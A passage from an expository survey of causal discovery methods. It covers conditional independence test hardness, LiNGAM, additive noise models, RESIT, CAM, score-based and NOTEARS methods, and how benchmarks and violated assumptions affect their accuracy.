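Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose Z is continuous and a test wrongly reports dependence between X and Y given Z at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Then the test also reports dependence at most 5 percent of the time when X and Y really are dependent given Z, for every kind of dependence and every sample size. It detects dependence no better than a procedure that ignores the data and reports dependence at random 5 percent of the time.

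*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why conditional independence is hard to test. Let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent normal noise with variance one. The digit varies enough that A and B correlate at about 0.89. They are independent given C, since C determines the digit, but no one would discover this without knowing to look at the thirtieth decimal. For any real conditional dependence, some hidden pattern of this sort would produce nearly indistinguishable data.

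Ordinary independence is easier to test than conditional independence. A researcher can shuffle the values of Y among people, which destroys any relationship with X, and compare the real data with the shuffled versions. If Z has only a few values, the researcher can shuffle Y among people with the same value of Z. When Z is continuous, no two people have the same value, so the researcher has to assume that people with similar values are comparable. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out useful tests, but each depends on an assumption such as smoothness or the much stronger assumption of linearity.

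Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumption is easier to judge. The researcher predicts X from Z and Y from Z with any regression method, multiplies the two residuals for each person, and tests whether the average product is zero. The test controls false positives in large samples if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, which is close to the requirement for double machine learning.

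This test detects only covariance between residuals. It misses a dependence that is positive at some values of Z and negative at others if the two cancel on average. When no variables are held fixed, it reduces to a test of ordinary covariance, so in the Z² example PC would still remove both true edges. Testing the residuals for full independence could instead report a conditional dependence that doesn't exist. Suppose X and Y each equal Z times separate, independent noise. They are independent given Z, but their residuals are dependent because both tend to be large when Z is far from zero.

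He et al. argue that the theorem's extreme cases don't explain why kernel tests so often report false dependences in practice. They attribute these false positives to errors in regressing the two variables on Z. If the regressions leave part of Z's influence in both variables, the residuals are related to each other, as they were when a straight line was fitted in the Z² example. In one simulation, 200 training observations led to many false positives at some kernel settings, while 1,000 kept the rate under control. Choosing the kernel that seems most sensitive can make the problem worse, because that kernel may be sensitive to the regression errors.

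### LiNGAM

Even a perfect test of independence finds only the equivalence class, and with two variables it can't orient the arrow. In *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2005) keep the linear equations and infer the arrow's direction from the shape of the noise distribution. Their linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM, assumes that there are no cycles or hidden common causes, and that the noise terms are independent and that at most one of them is normally distributed.

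Let X and N be independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + N. In the true direction, the residual is N, which has the same spread at every value of X. The regression of X on Y has a slope of ½, because X accounts for half the variance of Y, and its residual is

```
M = X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2
```

M is uncorrelated with Y because X and N have equal variances. But M and Y are not independent, so only the true direction has independent noise. If Y is 2, its highest value, X and N must both be 1, so M is zero. If Y is 0, N is −X and M can be anything from −1 to 1. A scatterplot of M against Y is a diamond, and the squares of M and Y have a correlation of −3/7, or about −0.43.

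This follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables each give every variable a nonzero weight, and the sums are independent of each other, then all the variables must be normal. Here Y and M are both weighted sums of X and N. Since X and N aren't normal, Y and M can't be independent.

For larger graphs, Shimizu and colleagues use independent component analysis, which searches for weighted sums of the observed variables that are independent. These sums are the noise terms, in unknown order and on unknown scales. In the two-variable example, the analysis might return 3X and 2Y − 2X. The sum 3X doesn't contain Y, so it must be X's noise. The other sum is Y's noise, and dividing it by 2 gives Y − X. So Y equals X plus noise, and the arrow runs from X to Y with a coefficient of 1. With more variables, the algorithm also looks for an order in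 which no later variable affects an earlier one.

LiNGAM identifies a single graph instead of an equivalence class, and it doesn't need faithfulness. If the noise in the wage model isn't normal, LiNGAM can recover the graph even when ability's two effects on wages cancel.

How well the method works depends on how far the noise is from normal. Noise often combines many small influences, and such sums tend toward a normal distribution. Spirtes and Zhang point out that a sum of independent parts is exactly normal only if every part is, so exactly normal noise should be rare. But they acknowledge that causal direction gets harder to detect as the noise approaches normality. If X and N were each the sum of ten evenly spread influences instead of one, the correlation between the squares of M and Y would shrink from −0.43 to about −0.03. A test based on this correlation would then need roughly 8,000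 observations, instead of a few dozen, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the dependence.

### If the equations are not quite linear

LiNGAM also depends on linearity, because without it non-normal noise contains no information about causal direction. For any continuous X and Y, let R be each person's percentile in Y among people with the same X. R is spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every value of X, so it is independent of X. X and R together determine Y, so Y is a function of X and independent noise. The same construction with the variables exchanged makes X a function of Y and independent noise, so both directions fit perfectly.

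Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller prove a broader version for macroeconomists, who use non-normality to infer unobserved shocks. If the equations can have any form, almost any transformation of the data could be one of the shocks. Assuming a non-normal distribution doesn't narrow the possibilities, since a suitable function can turn any continuous distribution into any other.

They also show that a slight curve can be enough to mislead linear methods. Let two hidden shocks, X and U, be independent and standard normal, and let the observed variables be

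```
Y1 = X + U
Y2 = g(X − U)
```

where g is a slightly curved function. X + U and X − U are independent because they are normal and uncorrelated, so Y1 and Y2 are independent too, and the curve makes Y2 non-normal. A linear analysis therefore takes Y1 and Y2 themselves for the two shocks. It attributes all the variation in Y1 to one shock, although each shock is responsible for half. This error doesn't shrink as g approaches a straight line, and no test can detect it, because the data fit the linear model perfectly. In a second example, both shocks are non-normal and the same thing happens.

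LiNGAM can be defended well against these examples. Each hidden shock directly affects both observed variables, which violates LiNGAM's assumption that there are no hidden common causes. LiNGAM would also correctly draw no arrow between Y1 and Y2, because neither affects the other. It would be wrong only about the shocks behind them, which matter more to macroeconomists than to someone looking for arrows between observed variables.

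A slight curve can reverse an arrow even when there are no hidden common causes. Let X and N be independent and standard normal, and let Y = X + 0.1X² + N. Without the squared term, the two directions would fit equally well. The squared term gives both Y and the backward residual, X − 0.5Y, a skewness of about 0.2 in absolute value, while X and the forward residual have almost none. LiNGAM assumes that any non-normality comes from the noise terms, so the likelihood is higher for the direction with the more skewed terms. With unlimited data, a version of LiNGAM that maximizes the likelihood would select the wrong direction, from Y to X.

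Checking the residuals could lead a researcher to favor the false direction. The straight-line residual correlates at about 0.14 with the square of X in the true direction, but at only 0.05 with the squared deviation of Y from its mean in the false direction. In a sample of 1,000, a researcher would almost certainly reject the true direction but would reject the false one only about a third of the time.

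In LiNGAM's defense, this example has normal noise, which the method also excludes. If X and N are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, LiNGAM still finds the right causal direction despite the same squared term. The forward residual then has a correlation of about 0.05 with the square of X, far weaker than the dependence in the backward direction. So LiNGAM can tolerate a slight curve when the noise is clearly non-normal. But a non-normal Y doesn't establish that the noise is non-normal, because the curve alone can make Y non-normal.

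Stronger curves can cause errors in LiNGAM even with evenly distributed noise. *Be careful with function forms in causal discovery with LiNGAM* (2024) simulated 1,000 observations in which two variables jointly caused a third. When the third was their product plus noise, a common version of LiNGAM recovered the graph, because the two causes varied over narrow ranges, where a product is nearly linear. When the third was one cause raised to the power of the other, the method missed both true arrows into it, reversed one of them and connected unrelated variables. This was a single simulated dataset, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

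Shimizu and colleagues recommend checking whether the estimated arrows can be arranged without cycles and whether the estimated noise terms are independent. They concede that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions. If the estimates pass both checks, they expect problems only from "pathological cases constructed by mischievous data designers". Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller's examples fit that description, but a slight curve with nearly normal noise is ordinary, and in a sample of 1,000 the wrong arrow would often pass both checks. Shimizu and colleagues present LiNGAM as a source of educated guesses for later experiments, which is more defensible than treating its graph as a finding.

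A researcher who suspects a curved relationship can also include the curve in the equation. In the example with the reversed arrow, regressing Y on both X and X² leaves the residual N, which is independent of X. Additive noise models extend this idea to curves of unknown shape.

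## How curved relationships reveal causal direction

In an additive noise model, each variable equals some function of its direct causes plus noise that is independent of those causes. LiNGAM is the special case in which every function is a straight line. *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) showed that if the function is curved, data on two variables are usually enough to tell which causes the other, even when the noise is normal and LiNGAM cannot determine the direction.

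Suppose X is spread evenly between −2 and 2, N is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the two are independent, and

```
Y = X³ + N
```

At every value of X, Y lies between X³ − 1 and X³ + 1, a width of 2. The width of the range of X, however, depends on the value of Y. If Y is 0, X³ lies between −1 and 1, so X also lies between −1 and 1, a width of 2. If Y is 7, X³ lies between 6 and 8, so X lies between 1.82 and 2, a width of about 0.18.

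A backward model, in which Y causes X, would have the form X = g(Y) + M, with M independent of Y. M would then have the same range at every value of Y. The function g can shift the range of X up or down, but no choice of g can shrink its width from 2 to 0.18, so no such model exists.

The width changes because the curve is nearly flat around zero and steep near 2. Where it is steep, a wide range of Y corresponds to a narrow range of X. Normal noise leaves no sharp edges to measure, but the distribution of X still changes shape or spread as Y changes.

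### The theorem and its exceptions

Hoyer and colleagues proved that backward models are rare. A short calculation shows why. If X = g(Y) + M, the logarithm of the joint density is L(x, y) = m(x − g(y)) + h(y), where m and h are the log densities of M and Y. Its second derivatives satisfy

```
L_xx / L_xy = −1 / g′(y)
```

so this ratio can't depend on x. In the true direction, let Y = f(X) + N, with X and N both standard normal. The same ratio is then

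```
[ −1 − f′(x)² + (y − f(x)) f″(x) ] / f′(x)
```

The factor multiplying y is f″/f′, which must be the same at every x, so f can only be a straight line or an exponential curve. An exponential curve fails because the remaining terms still change with x, which leaves only a straight line. With normal variables, any curve therefore rules out the backward model.

For other distributions, the same condition becomes a third-order differential equation for the log density of X. Once the function and the noise distribution are fixed, three numbers determine each solution. The distributions of X that allow a backward model therefore lie in a three-dimensional subset of the infinite-dimensional set of all possible distributions.

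The main exception is the linear model with normal noise, which fits equally well in both directions. Kun Zhang and Aapo Hyvärinen later proved that all exceptions fall into five classes. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) describes the function in each class as either a straight line or a curve that only rises or only falls, and that flattens out at one end. A curve that turns around, such as a U shape, therefore always reveals the direction.

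One exception is a linear model with non-normal noise. Let Y = −X + N, where X and N both follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution often used for extreme values. LiNGAM can identify the direction because no linear backward model exists. But the curved model X = log(1 + exp(−Y)) + M, with a suitable M independent of Y, gives the same joint density, so a researcher who allows for curves can no longer identify the direction.

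The theorem assumes that every value of X and of the noise is possible, so it doesn't cover the cubic example, which relies on the width argument instead. Without that assumption there are further exceptions. Suppose X is spread evenly over two separate intervals, from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, and the noise is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. Let f be −1.5 on the first interval and 1.5 on the second. The data then fill two squares and look the same when X and Y are exchanged. This is possible because f changes only between the intervals, where there are no data.

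### What a one-way fit proves

By the theorem, if X causes Y with additive noise, a backward additive model almost never exists. The theorem doesn't prove the converse that a researcher needs, which is that X must be the cause if only the model from X to Y fits. Y might still cause X in some way that isn't additive. In the cubic example, Y could be the cause if the noise in X somehow had a width of 2 at Y = 0 and 0.18 at Y = 7.

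Janzing and Steudel (2009) argue in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* that if Y is the cause, an additive model from X to Y is unlikely to fit, because that would require a coincidence. The distribution of Y and the mechanism that produces X from it should be unrelated, yet the fit would depend on a precise match between them. Suppose values of Y above 7 became twice as common while the mechanism stayed the same. The noise would become lopsided at X = 1.9, where Y ranges from 5.9 to 7.9, but stay even at X = 1, so the additive model would no longer fit.

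This is a good argument, but it makes the conclusion plausible rather than certain. Mooij and colleagues treat the inference as an empirical assumption and compare it to Occam's razor. They also assume that X and Y have no hidden common cause and do not claim that the method can distinguish causation from confounding.

For two variables, Hoyer and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Test whether X and Y are independent. If they are, infer no causal relationship.
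2. Fit a flexible regression of Y on X and test whether the residuals are independent of X.
3. Do the same with X and Y exchanged.
4. If only one direction passes, infer that direction. If both pass, the data can't decide. If neither passes, the model is wrong.

On data from the Old Faithful geyser, the model in which an eruption's length determines the wait until the next eruption passed the test with a p-value of 0.5, while the reverse model failed with a p-value of about 4 in a billion. When each wait was paired with the length of the eruption that followed it, both directions failed.

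Errors in the fitted curve can make residuals look dependent even in the true direction, so it is hard to set a threshold for rejecting a direction. Mooij and colleagues avoid setting one by choosing the direction with the less dependent residuals. They prove that this finds the right direction in large samples if an additive noise model holds in exactly one direction. But a researcher who only compares the two directions gets an answer even when neither model fits, with no warning that this has happened.

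### One curve among straight lines

Peters and colleagues extended the theorem to any number of variables. If there are no hidden common causes or cycles, and each arrow satisfies a version of the two-variable condition, the data determine the whole graph, not just its Markov equivalence class. Instead of faithfulness, the result requires only that every function change with each of its inputs.

The condition has to hold within groups of people who are alike on other variables, which makes it stricter than it looks. Take the wage model with normal noise, and let ability affect schooling through a curve f:

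```
S = f(A) + U_S
W = 0.3 S + 0.4 A + U_W
```

Schooling and wages are not normally distributed in the whole population. But among people with the same ability they are, and they are related by a straight line, so the arrow between them can point either way. The reversed model is

```
W = 0.4 A + 0.3 f(A) + noise
S = k(A) + b W + noise
```

for a suitable function k and number b. It implies exactly the same data, although ability now has a curved effect on wages.

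In *Causal inference in partially linear structural equation models*, Rothenhäusler, Ernest and Bühlmann (2018) worked out which arrows the data determine when some effects are linear and others nonlinear, the noise is normal and the causes' effects add up. Under faithfulness, one can start from any graph that fits the data and reach all the others by reversing one arrow at a time. An arrow can be reversed if its effect is linear and the two variables it connects have the same other direct causes.

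In the fully linear wage model, six graphs fit the data. If the effect of ability on schooling is curved, two graphs remain, and schooling causes wages in only one of them. If the effect of schooling on wages is curved instead, three graphs remain, and schooling causes wages in all of them. A curve may therefore not help with the effect a researcher cares about if it lies elsewhere in the graph.

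Rothenhäusler and colleagues' theory requires normal noise. Non-normal noise usually makes causal direction easier to identify in linear models, but the Gumbel example shows that it can make the direction harder to identify when the model also allows curved relationships.

### Removing one variable at a time

With several variables, a researcher could in principle test every graph, but seven variables already allow 1,138,779,265 of them. RESIT (regression with subsequent independence test), by Peters and colleagues, avoids this search. It relies on the fact that if a variable affects none of the others, its noise is independent of all of them. The procedure has two phases:

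1. Regress each variable on all the others and measure how strongly its residuals depend on them. Put the variable with the least dependent residuals last in the causal order, remove it, and repeat with the rest.
2. Give each variable arrows from all the variables before it in the order. Then drop each arrow whose removal leaves the residuals independent of the earlier variables.

In the earlier example, X and Y each equal Z² plus separate noise, e1 and e2, and PC with partial correlations got every edge wrong. In RESIT, regressing X on Y and Z leaves e1, and regressing Y on X and Z leaves e2. Each residual is independent of the variables used in its regression. But X and Y can't predict whether Z is positive or negative, so regressing Z on them leaves Z itself, and its size is clearly related to both. RESIT therefore removes X or Y first and, with enough data, puts Z at the start of the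 order. In the second phase, it drops the arrow between X and Y because regressing on Z alone leaves independent residuals, and this gives the true graph.

Peters and colleagues prove that RESIT finds the correct graph if the regressions and independence tests are perfect. The number of tests grows only with the square of the number of variables. The tests are hard, though, because detecting any kind of dependence between a residual and many variables at once can require huge samples. A mistake in an early round also affects every later one.

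### Comparing residual variances

*CAM* (Bühlmann, Peters and Ernest, 2013), short for causal additive models, replaces independence tests with a likelihood. It assumes that the noise is normal and that each cause contributes its own curve, without interactions. For any order of the variables, the researcher regresses each variable on those before it. The best order has the smallest product of residual variances.

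If Z and both noise terms in the Z² example are standard normal, starting with Z gives three residual variances of 1, so their product is 1. Starting with X gives a product of at least 3, because X has a variance of 3 and the later residual variances can't fall below 1.

CAM finds an order of the variables before choosing which arrows to keep. Extra arrows don't change the best attainable product, so the order search needs no penalty for complexity. Choosing the arrows is then an ordinary problem of selecting variables in a regression. Seven variables have only 5,040 possible orders, far fewer than the number of graphs, but for larger sets CAM has to search greedily. When there are many variables, it first uses regressions to narrow down which pairs might be connected.

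Jakobsen, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Structure Learning for Directed Trees*, point out that no theorem guarantees that this greedy search finds the best order. For the simpler case in which the graph is connected and each variable has at most one direct cause, they show that a fast algorithm is guaranteed to find the best-scoring graph.

How clearly the true direction wins depends on how curved the relationship is. Let X and N be standard normal and

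```
Y = X + b X² + N
```

For small b, the log-likelihood per observation is higher in the true direction by about 0.9b². With b = 0.1, the value at which a version of LiNGAM reversed the arrow, 1,000 observations give the true direction an expected log-likelihood advantage of about 9. This advantage is usually enough to identify the true direction if the researcher can estimate the curves well. With b = 0.02, the expected advantage is only about 0.35, which is hardly any evidence.

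Jakobsen and colleagues call the smallest such difference between the true graph and its rivals the identifiability gap. They prove that their method still works if the gap shrinks as the sample grows, provided it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n and the regressions are accurate enough. Hoyer and colleagues saw the same problem in simulations with 300 observations and a cubic term, where they could identify the direction only when the curve was strong enough. A realistic sample may therefore not reveal the direction of a nearly straight relationship, even though the theorem covers it.

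### When the likelihood prefers the wrong direction

More data solve that problem if the noise is normal, but otherwise they can make a wrong answer look more certain. Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2023), in *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery*, prove this for data from a linear model with non-normal noise. If a researcher uses flexible regressions and a normal likelihood, every wrong order scores at least as well as the true one, and strictly better whenever one of its regressions is curved.

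With straight-line regression, the product of the variances is the same for every order of the variables. For example, suppose X and N are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and Y = 3X + N. In the true direction, X and the residual each have a variance of 1/3, so the product is 0.111. In the wrong direction, Y has a variance of 10/3 and regressing X on Y leaves a residual variance of 1/30, so the product is again 0.111.

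The true relationship is straight, so a flexible regression can't improve on a straight line in that direction. In the wrong direction, the average of X at a given Y bends near the ends of the range, and fitting that bend reduces the residual variance to 0.0309 and the product to 0.103. This gives the wrong direction an expected log-likelihood advantage of about 38 with 1,000 observations.

RESIT would not make this mistake with enough data. The range of X is 2/3 wide when Y is 0 and shrinks to zero as Y approaches 4, so the backward residuals clearly depend on Y. A linear analysis with a normal likelihood would also be safer, since it would leave the direction undecided.

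Wrongly assuming normal noise can reverse the inferred causal direction even when the relationship is slightly curved. In *Causal Discovery with Score Matching on Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise*, Montagna, Noceti and colleagues (2023) compared a linear model with one that raises the cause to the power 1.1, both with uniform noise. Assuming normal noise favored the wrong direction in both models, by a larger margin in the curved one. Using the actual noise distributions gave the right direction in both.

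Stronger curvature usually makes the causal direction easier to identify. Schultheiss and Bühlmann show that if the cause is distributed symmetrically around zero and the effect is a symmetric U-shaped function of it, using the normal likelihood gives the right direction whatever the noise distribution. The cubic example also has non-normal noise, and the product of variances is 0.44 in the true direction and about 1.4 in the other.

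Two weather datasets illustrate the difference. From April to September, temperature rises and then falls with the day of the year, and normal scoring correctly identified the day as the cause. Temperature rises almost linearly with solar radiation, and normal scoring wrongly picked temperature as the cause. It also failed for the day of the year when Schultheiss and Bühlmann used only the first 183 days. For both the April-to-September and the solar data, independence tests rejected the additive model in both directions, but choosing the direction with the less dependent residuals gave the right answer.

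This is a serious weakness of normal scoring, because the relationships it fails on are common in practice. Here, using a flexible regression instead of a straight line causes the error unless the method also allows for non-normal noise, yet a researcher may choose the flexible regression because it seems safer.

### Derivatives of the log density

The curvature of the joint density can also reveal a variable that affects none of the others. *Score matching enables causal discovery of nonlinear additive noise models* (Rolland, Cevher and colleagues, 2022) uses this curvature in a method called SCORE. The name refers to the statistical term for the derivative of the log density, not to the scores that GES assigns to graphs.

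Let Y = X² + N, with X and N standard normal. Apart from a constant, the log density is

```
L = −x²/2 − (y − x²)²/2
```

Suppose y = x² + noise, where x and the noise are independent standard normal variables. The second derivative of the log joint density is −1 with respect to y and −1 − 6x² + 2y with respect to x, so only the first is the same at every data point. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the noise is normal and every effect is nonlinear, the second derivative with respect to a variable is constant if and only if that variable affects no others.

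SCORE estimates these derivatives from the data, finds the variable whose second derivative varies least, and places it last in the causal order. It then removes that variable and repeats, so it needs only one round per variable. Once the order is complete, it prunes superfluous arrows much as CAM does. If the relationship is linear and the variables are normally distributed, both second derivatives are constant and the method can't order the variables.

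With non-normal noise, the second derivative can vary even for a variable that has no effects. NoGAM, the method of Montagna and colleagues, uses the first derivative instead. In the example, the derivative with respect to y is −(y − x²), which equals −N. Regressing Y on X leaves N as the residual, so the residual predicts the derivative perfectly. The derivative with respect to x is −x + 2xN. Regressing X on Y leaves X as the residual, because X is equally likely to be positive or negative at any value of Y. X alone can't predict this derivative perfectly, because the derivative also depends on N.

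NoGAM therefore regresses each variable on all the others, tries to predict the variable's derivative from its residual, and removes the variable with the smallest prediction error. The noise can have any distribution that meets the conditions of the identifiability theorem. This avoids the error in normal scoring, but the researcher must estimate both the regressions and the derivatives of a density in many dimensions.

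### Continuous optimization over graphs

All these methods find an order first. NOTEARS, which Xun Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, optimizes the strengths of all possible arrows at once. In the linear version, a matrix W holds one coefficient for each possible arrow among d variables. The graph has no cycles exactly when

```
trace( exp(W ∘ W) ) − d = 0
```

where W ∘ W contains the squared coefficients. The left side adds up the products of squared coefficients around every loop, and the squares prevent loops from canceling. With two variables, a coefficient a in one direction and b in the other, it equals 2cosh(ab) − 2, which is zero only if a or b is zero.

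Because this expression is smooth, a standard optimizer can reduce the squared residuals while pushing the expression toward zero. Nonlinear versions replace the coefficients with neural networks and measure an arrow's strength by how much one variable's function changes with another variable. According to Montagna and colleagues, one such method, GraN-DAG, assumes normal noise, so the scoring problem above can also affect it.

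Jakobsen and colleagues note that the optimization isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, since it can stop at one that is only locally the best. They also mention a debate about whether these methods exploit artifacts in simulated data. One possible artifact is the scale of the variables. Let Y = X + N, with X and N independent and standard normal, so that the direction can't be identified without further assumptions. The variances of the cause and the residual add up to 1 + 1 = 2 in the true direction and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 in the other, so least squares picks the true direction, which has the smaller total. If someone records Y in units twice as large, the totals become 1.25 and 1, and least squares picks the wrong direction.

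The comparison in the original units is legitimate if all noise terms have the same variance. Peters and colleagues cite a proof that a linear model with normal noise is identifiable under this assumption. But changing a variable's units changes its noise variance, so the assumption makes little sense for variables measured in, say, years and dollars.

### When the noise does not simply add

Chance events may change wages by a percentage rather than by a fixed amount. The spread of wages is then larger where wages are higher, and an additive noise model fails in the true direction. Zhang and Hyvärinen (2008), in *Distinguishing Causes from Effects using Nonlinear Acyclic Causal Models*, proposed a post-nonlinear model, which adds the noise first and then transforms the sum:

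```
Y = g( f(X) + N )
```

The outer function g must be invertible. If g is the exponential function, for example, taking the logarithm of Y restores additive noise. When g is unknown, the researcher must estimate it together with f so that the recovered noise is independent of X. As with additive noise, the causal direction is identifiable except in a limited set of cases. Peters and colleagues show that this result extends to many variables but warn that these models are harder to fit.

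A location-scale model lets the cause change both the average and the spread of the effect:

```
Y = f(X) + g(X) N
```

Schultheiss and Bühlmann describe the location-scale model's identifiability guarantees as similar to those for additive noise when a researcher tests for independence. But the model is also more flexible in the wrong direction. In the cubic example, X is spread evenly over some interval at every value of Y, and only the interval's center and width change. A location-scale model can match any center and width, so it fits perfectly from Y to X, and the evidence for the true direction disappears. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, which assume that the noise can take any value.

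Normal scoring also becomes less reliable with location-scale models. In Schultheiss and Bühlmann's analysis, allowing the noise's spread to vary typically improves the backward direction's fit, even when the true noise has constant spread. Relaxing the additive assumption therefore makes rejecting the true direction less likely, but it also makes the wrong direction easier to fit. If noise can enter in any way, both directions always fit.

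### Leaving out an intermediate variable

Even if every direct effect has additive noise, the relationship between the measured variables may not. Suppose schooling X raises skill M, skill affects wages Y through a curve, and nobody measures skill:

```
M = X + N1
Y = M² + N2  =  X² + 2 X N1 + N1² + N2
```

The term 2XN1 makes the effect of the noise depend on X. With standard normal noise, the variance of Y is 3 at X = 0 and 19 at X = 2, so no regression of Y on X can leave residuals independent of X, even though X causes Y without confounding.

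A linear model remains linear with independent noise when an intermediate variable M is left out. If M = aX + N1 and Y = bM + N2, then Y = abX + (bN1 + N2). In a nonlinear model, the noise stays additive only under special conditions, for instance if M is a curved function of X plus noise and Y is linear in M.

In *Causal Discovery with Cascade Nonlinear Additive Noise Models*, Cai, Qiao and colleagues (2019) show that the post-nonlinear model has the same weakness. A location-scale model also fails on the example above, because the noise in Y is skewed at X = 0 and nearly normal when X is large. Cai and colleagues model the missing steps explicitly. Their method uses a neural network to infer the hidden noise terms, fits a chain of additive noise models in each direction, and chooses the direction with the higher likelihood. They argue that the direction is undetermined only in restrictive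 cases, but the method assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause.

Hidden steps cause further trouble when there are more variables. Suppose a measured variable D affects X and Y through separate unmeasured intermediates:

```
X = (D + N1)² + e1
Y = (D + N2)² + e2
```

In a linear model, regressing X and Y on D would leave independent residuals, and a researcher could conclude that neither variable affects the other. Here the residuals contain 2DN1 and 2DN2, which share the factor D, so they are dependent even though X and Y are independent given D. The same thing happened in the earlier example of two variables that each equal Z times separate noise.

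Maeda and Shimizu (2021), in *Discovery of Causal Additive Models in the Presence of Unobserved Variables*, prove that regression and independence tests can't determine the relationship between two variables connected in either of these ways. But the tests can detect that such a connection exists. Their method draws an arrow only where some regression leaves independent residuals and marks the other connected pairs as undetermined.

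This is a more cautious use of the theory, but it could leave many pairs undetermined. Most causes that social scientists and medical researchers study act through unmeasured steps, so whether the noise is additive depends partly on which variables are in the dataset.

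## How well discovery methods work on data

Researchers have to test a method on real samples to learn how often it gets the causal direction right, because theorems about unlimited data don't establish this. The tests require datasets whose causal graph is already known, and few such datasets exist.

### Real causes and effects

Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 datasets in meteorology, biology, medicine, economics and other fields. They included only pairs for which they could argue from background knowledge which variable was the cause. For example, a weather station's altitude affects its average temperature, not the reverse. They tested whether each method could infer the causal direction of 95 of these pairs from the numbers alone. Some datasets supplied several pairs, such as the age of an abalone (a sea snail) with different measures of its weight, so they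 weighted the pairs to make each dataset count once.

The original additive noise method was right 63 percent of the time, plus or minus 10 points. This is weak evidence that it beats chance, since random guessing would get at least 23 of 37 independent pairs right about one time in ten. The method's confidence was more informative. When X was the cause in one pair and Y was the cause in another, the method favored X more strongly in the first pair about 74 percent of the time.

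Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, enough that some will do well by luck. They estimated that an accuracy of 65 percent would be statistically significant only with about 120 independent pairs, and concluded that the field needed more test data before more methods.

The benchmark also showed that some earlier successes were fragile. Methods that assume normal distributions did very well on simulated data with roughly normal variables, but hardly better than chance on the real pairs. Another family of methods had reached about 80 percent accuracy on an earlier, smaller collection. On the larger one, some versions of these methods fell to chance when Mooij and colleagues added noise a billionth the size of each variable's standard deviation. Noise that small barely changes the data, but it removes the repeated values that rounding creates, which had affected the results.

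One of that family's best methods on the real pairs did little more than compare each variable's standard deviation with its range, and it failed on the simulated data. A method can evidently score well because of an incidental feature of the test data, and simulated data had such features too.

### How simulated data gave the answer away

Researchers test most discovery methods on simulated data because they can then check every arrow. They usually draw a random graph, draw coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and give every variable noise of the same variance. Take a chain of three variables with coefficients of 1 and noise variances of 1:

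```
X1 = U1             variance 1
X2 = X1 + U2        variance 2
X3 = X2 + U3        variance 3
```

In 2021 Alexander Reisach and colleagues pointed out that variances tend to rise along the causal order in standard benchmarks, because each variable inherits the variance of its cause and adds its own noise. They proposed a deliberately simple baseline that sorts the variables by variance to estimate the causal order, then regresses each variable on those before it.

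NOTEARS benefits from the same pattern because it minimizes squared residuals. Yi, He and colleagues (2025) measured this benefit in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*. On graphs of 10 variables with linear effects, NOTEARS made an average of 1.5 errors, where an error is an arrow that must be added, removed or reversed. When every variable was rescaled to a variance of one, it made 18.0. PC, which uses only correlations, made 12.4 errors both times, and random graphs had about 26. Rescaling does not change which variables cause which, so most of the apparent advantage of NOTEARS over PC came from the variances.

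Rescaling removes the pattern in the variances but leaves another in the correlations. In the chain, X1 and X2 correlate at √(1/2), or 0.71, while X2 and X3 correlate at √(2/3), or 0.82. The correlation rises because each successive variable's own noise makes up a smaller share of its variance.

In *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) prove that this pattern can reveal most of the graph. Their theorem covers linear models in which all noise terms have equal variance before rescaling, every coefficient is larger than 1 in absolute value, and the graph has no loops even when the arrows' directions are ignored. Independence tests can leave whole groups of connected arrows without a direction. Someone who knows that the simulator meets these conditions can orient all but at most one arrow in each group, while without that knowledge they can't orient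 any if the noise is normal.

Ormaniec and colleagues propose rescaling each variable as soon as the simulator has generated it, before it affects anything else. The chain becomes

```
X2 = (X1 + U2) / √2
X3 = (X2 + U3) / √2
```

and both correlations are 0.71. For linear models with normal noise and loop-free graphs, they prove that every graph in the equivalence class can then produce the same data with the same coefficients, so knowing how the simulator works no longer helps.

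Internal rescaling also keeps the noise from becoming negligible. With a coefficient of 2 at every step, the tenth variable in an ordinary chain has a variance of about 350,000, and its own noise contributes only 1 of that. With internal rescaling, each variable after the first gets a fifth of its variance from its own noise.

In experiments, the simple sorting baselines lost their advantage on internally rescaled data. PC and GES did better on this data than on ordinary rescaled data, especially in large graphs. Ormaniec and colleagues think this is because independence tests become unreliable when one variable almost determines the next. The usual simulations had therefore made some methods look better than they are and others look worse. Variance may well build up along some real causal chains, so internally rescaled data aren't necessarily more realistic. But a method that succeeds on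 them can't be relying on these two patterns.

### When the assumptions fail

Even a fair simulation may satisfy every assumption a method makes, but real data seldom do. In *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching*, Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) generated more than 60,000 datasets and ran 11 methods on them. They began with nonlinear effects and Gaussian noise, which suit most of the methods, and then violated one assumption at a time. Their main results are for dense graphs of 20 variables with 1,000 observations.

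Most methods became much less accurate. With hidden common causes, or with measurement errors whose variance was 0.8 times that of the true values, only SCORE, DAS and NoGAM, three related methods that use derivatives of the log density, still ordered the variables better than chance. Although their orderings were partly right, their graphs were only slightly better than random ones under heavy measurement error, and the other methods' graphs were no better than random.

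Among the methods designed for nonlinear effects, only NoGAM recovered the order of the variables better than chance when the effects were linear and the noise was non-normal. This matters because a real dataset probably contains both nonlinear and nearly linear relationships. Effects that canceled each other did little harm, because cancellation hides an arrow in the data without changing the order of the variables.

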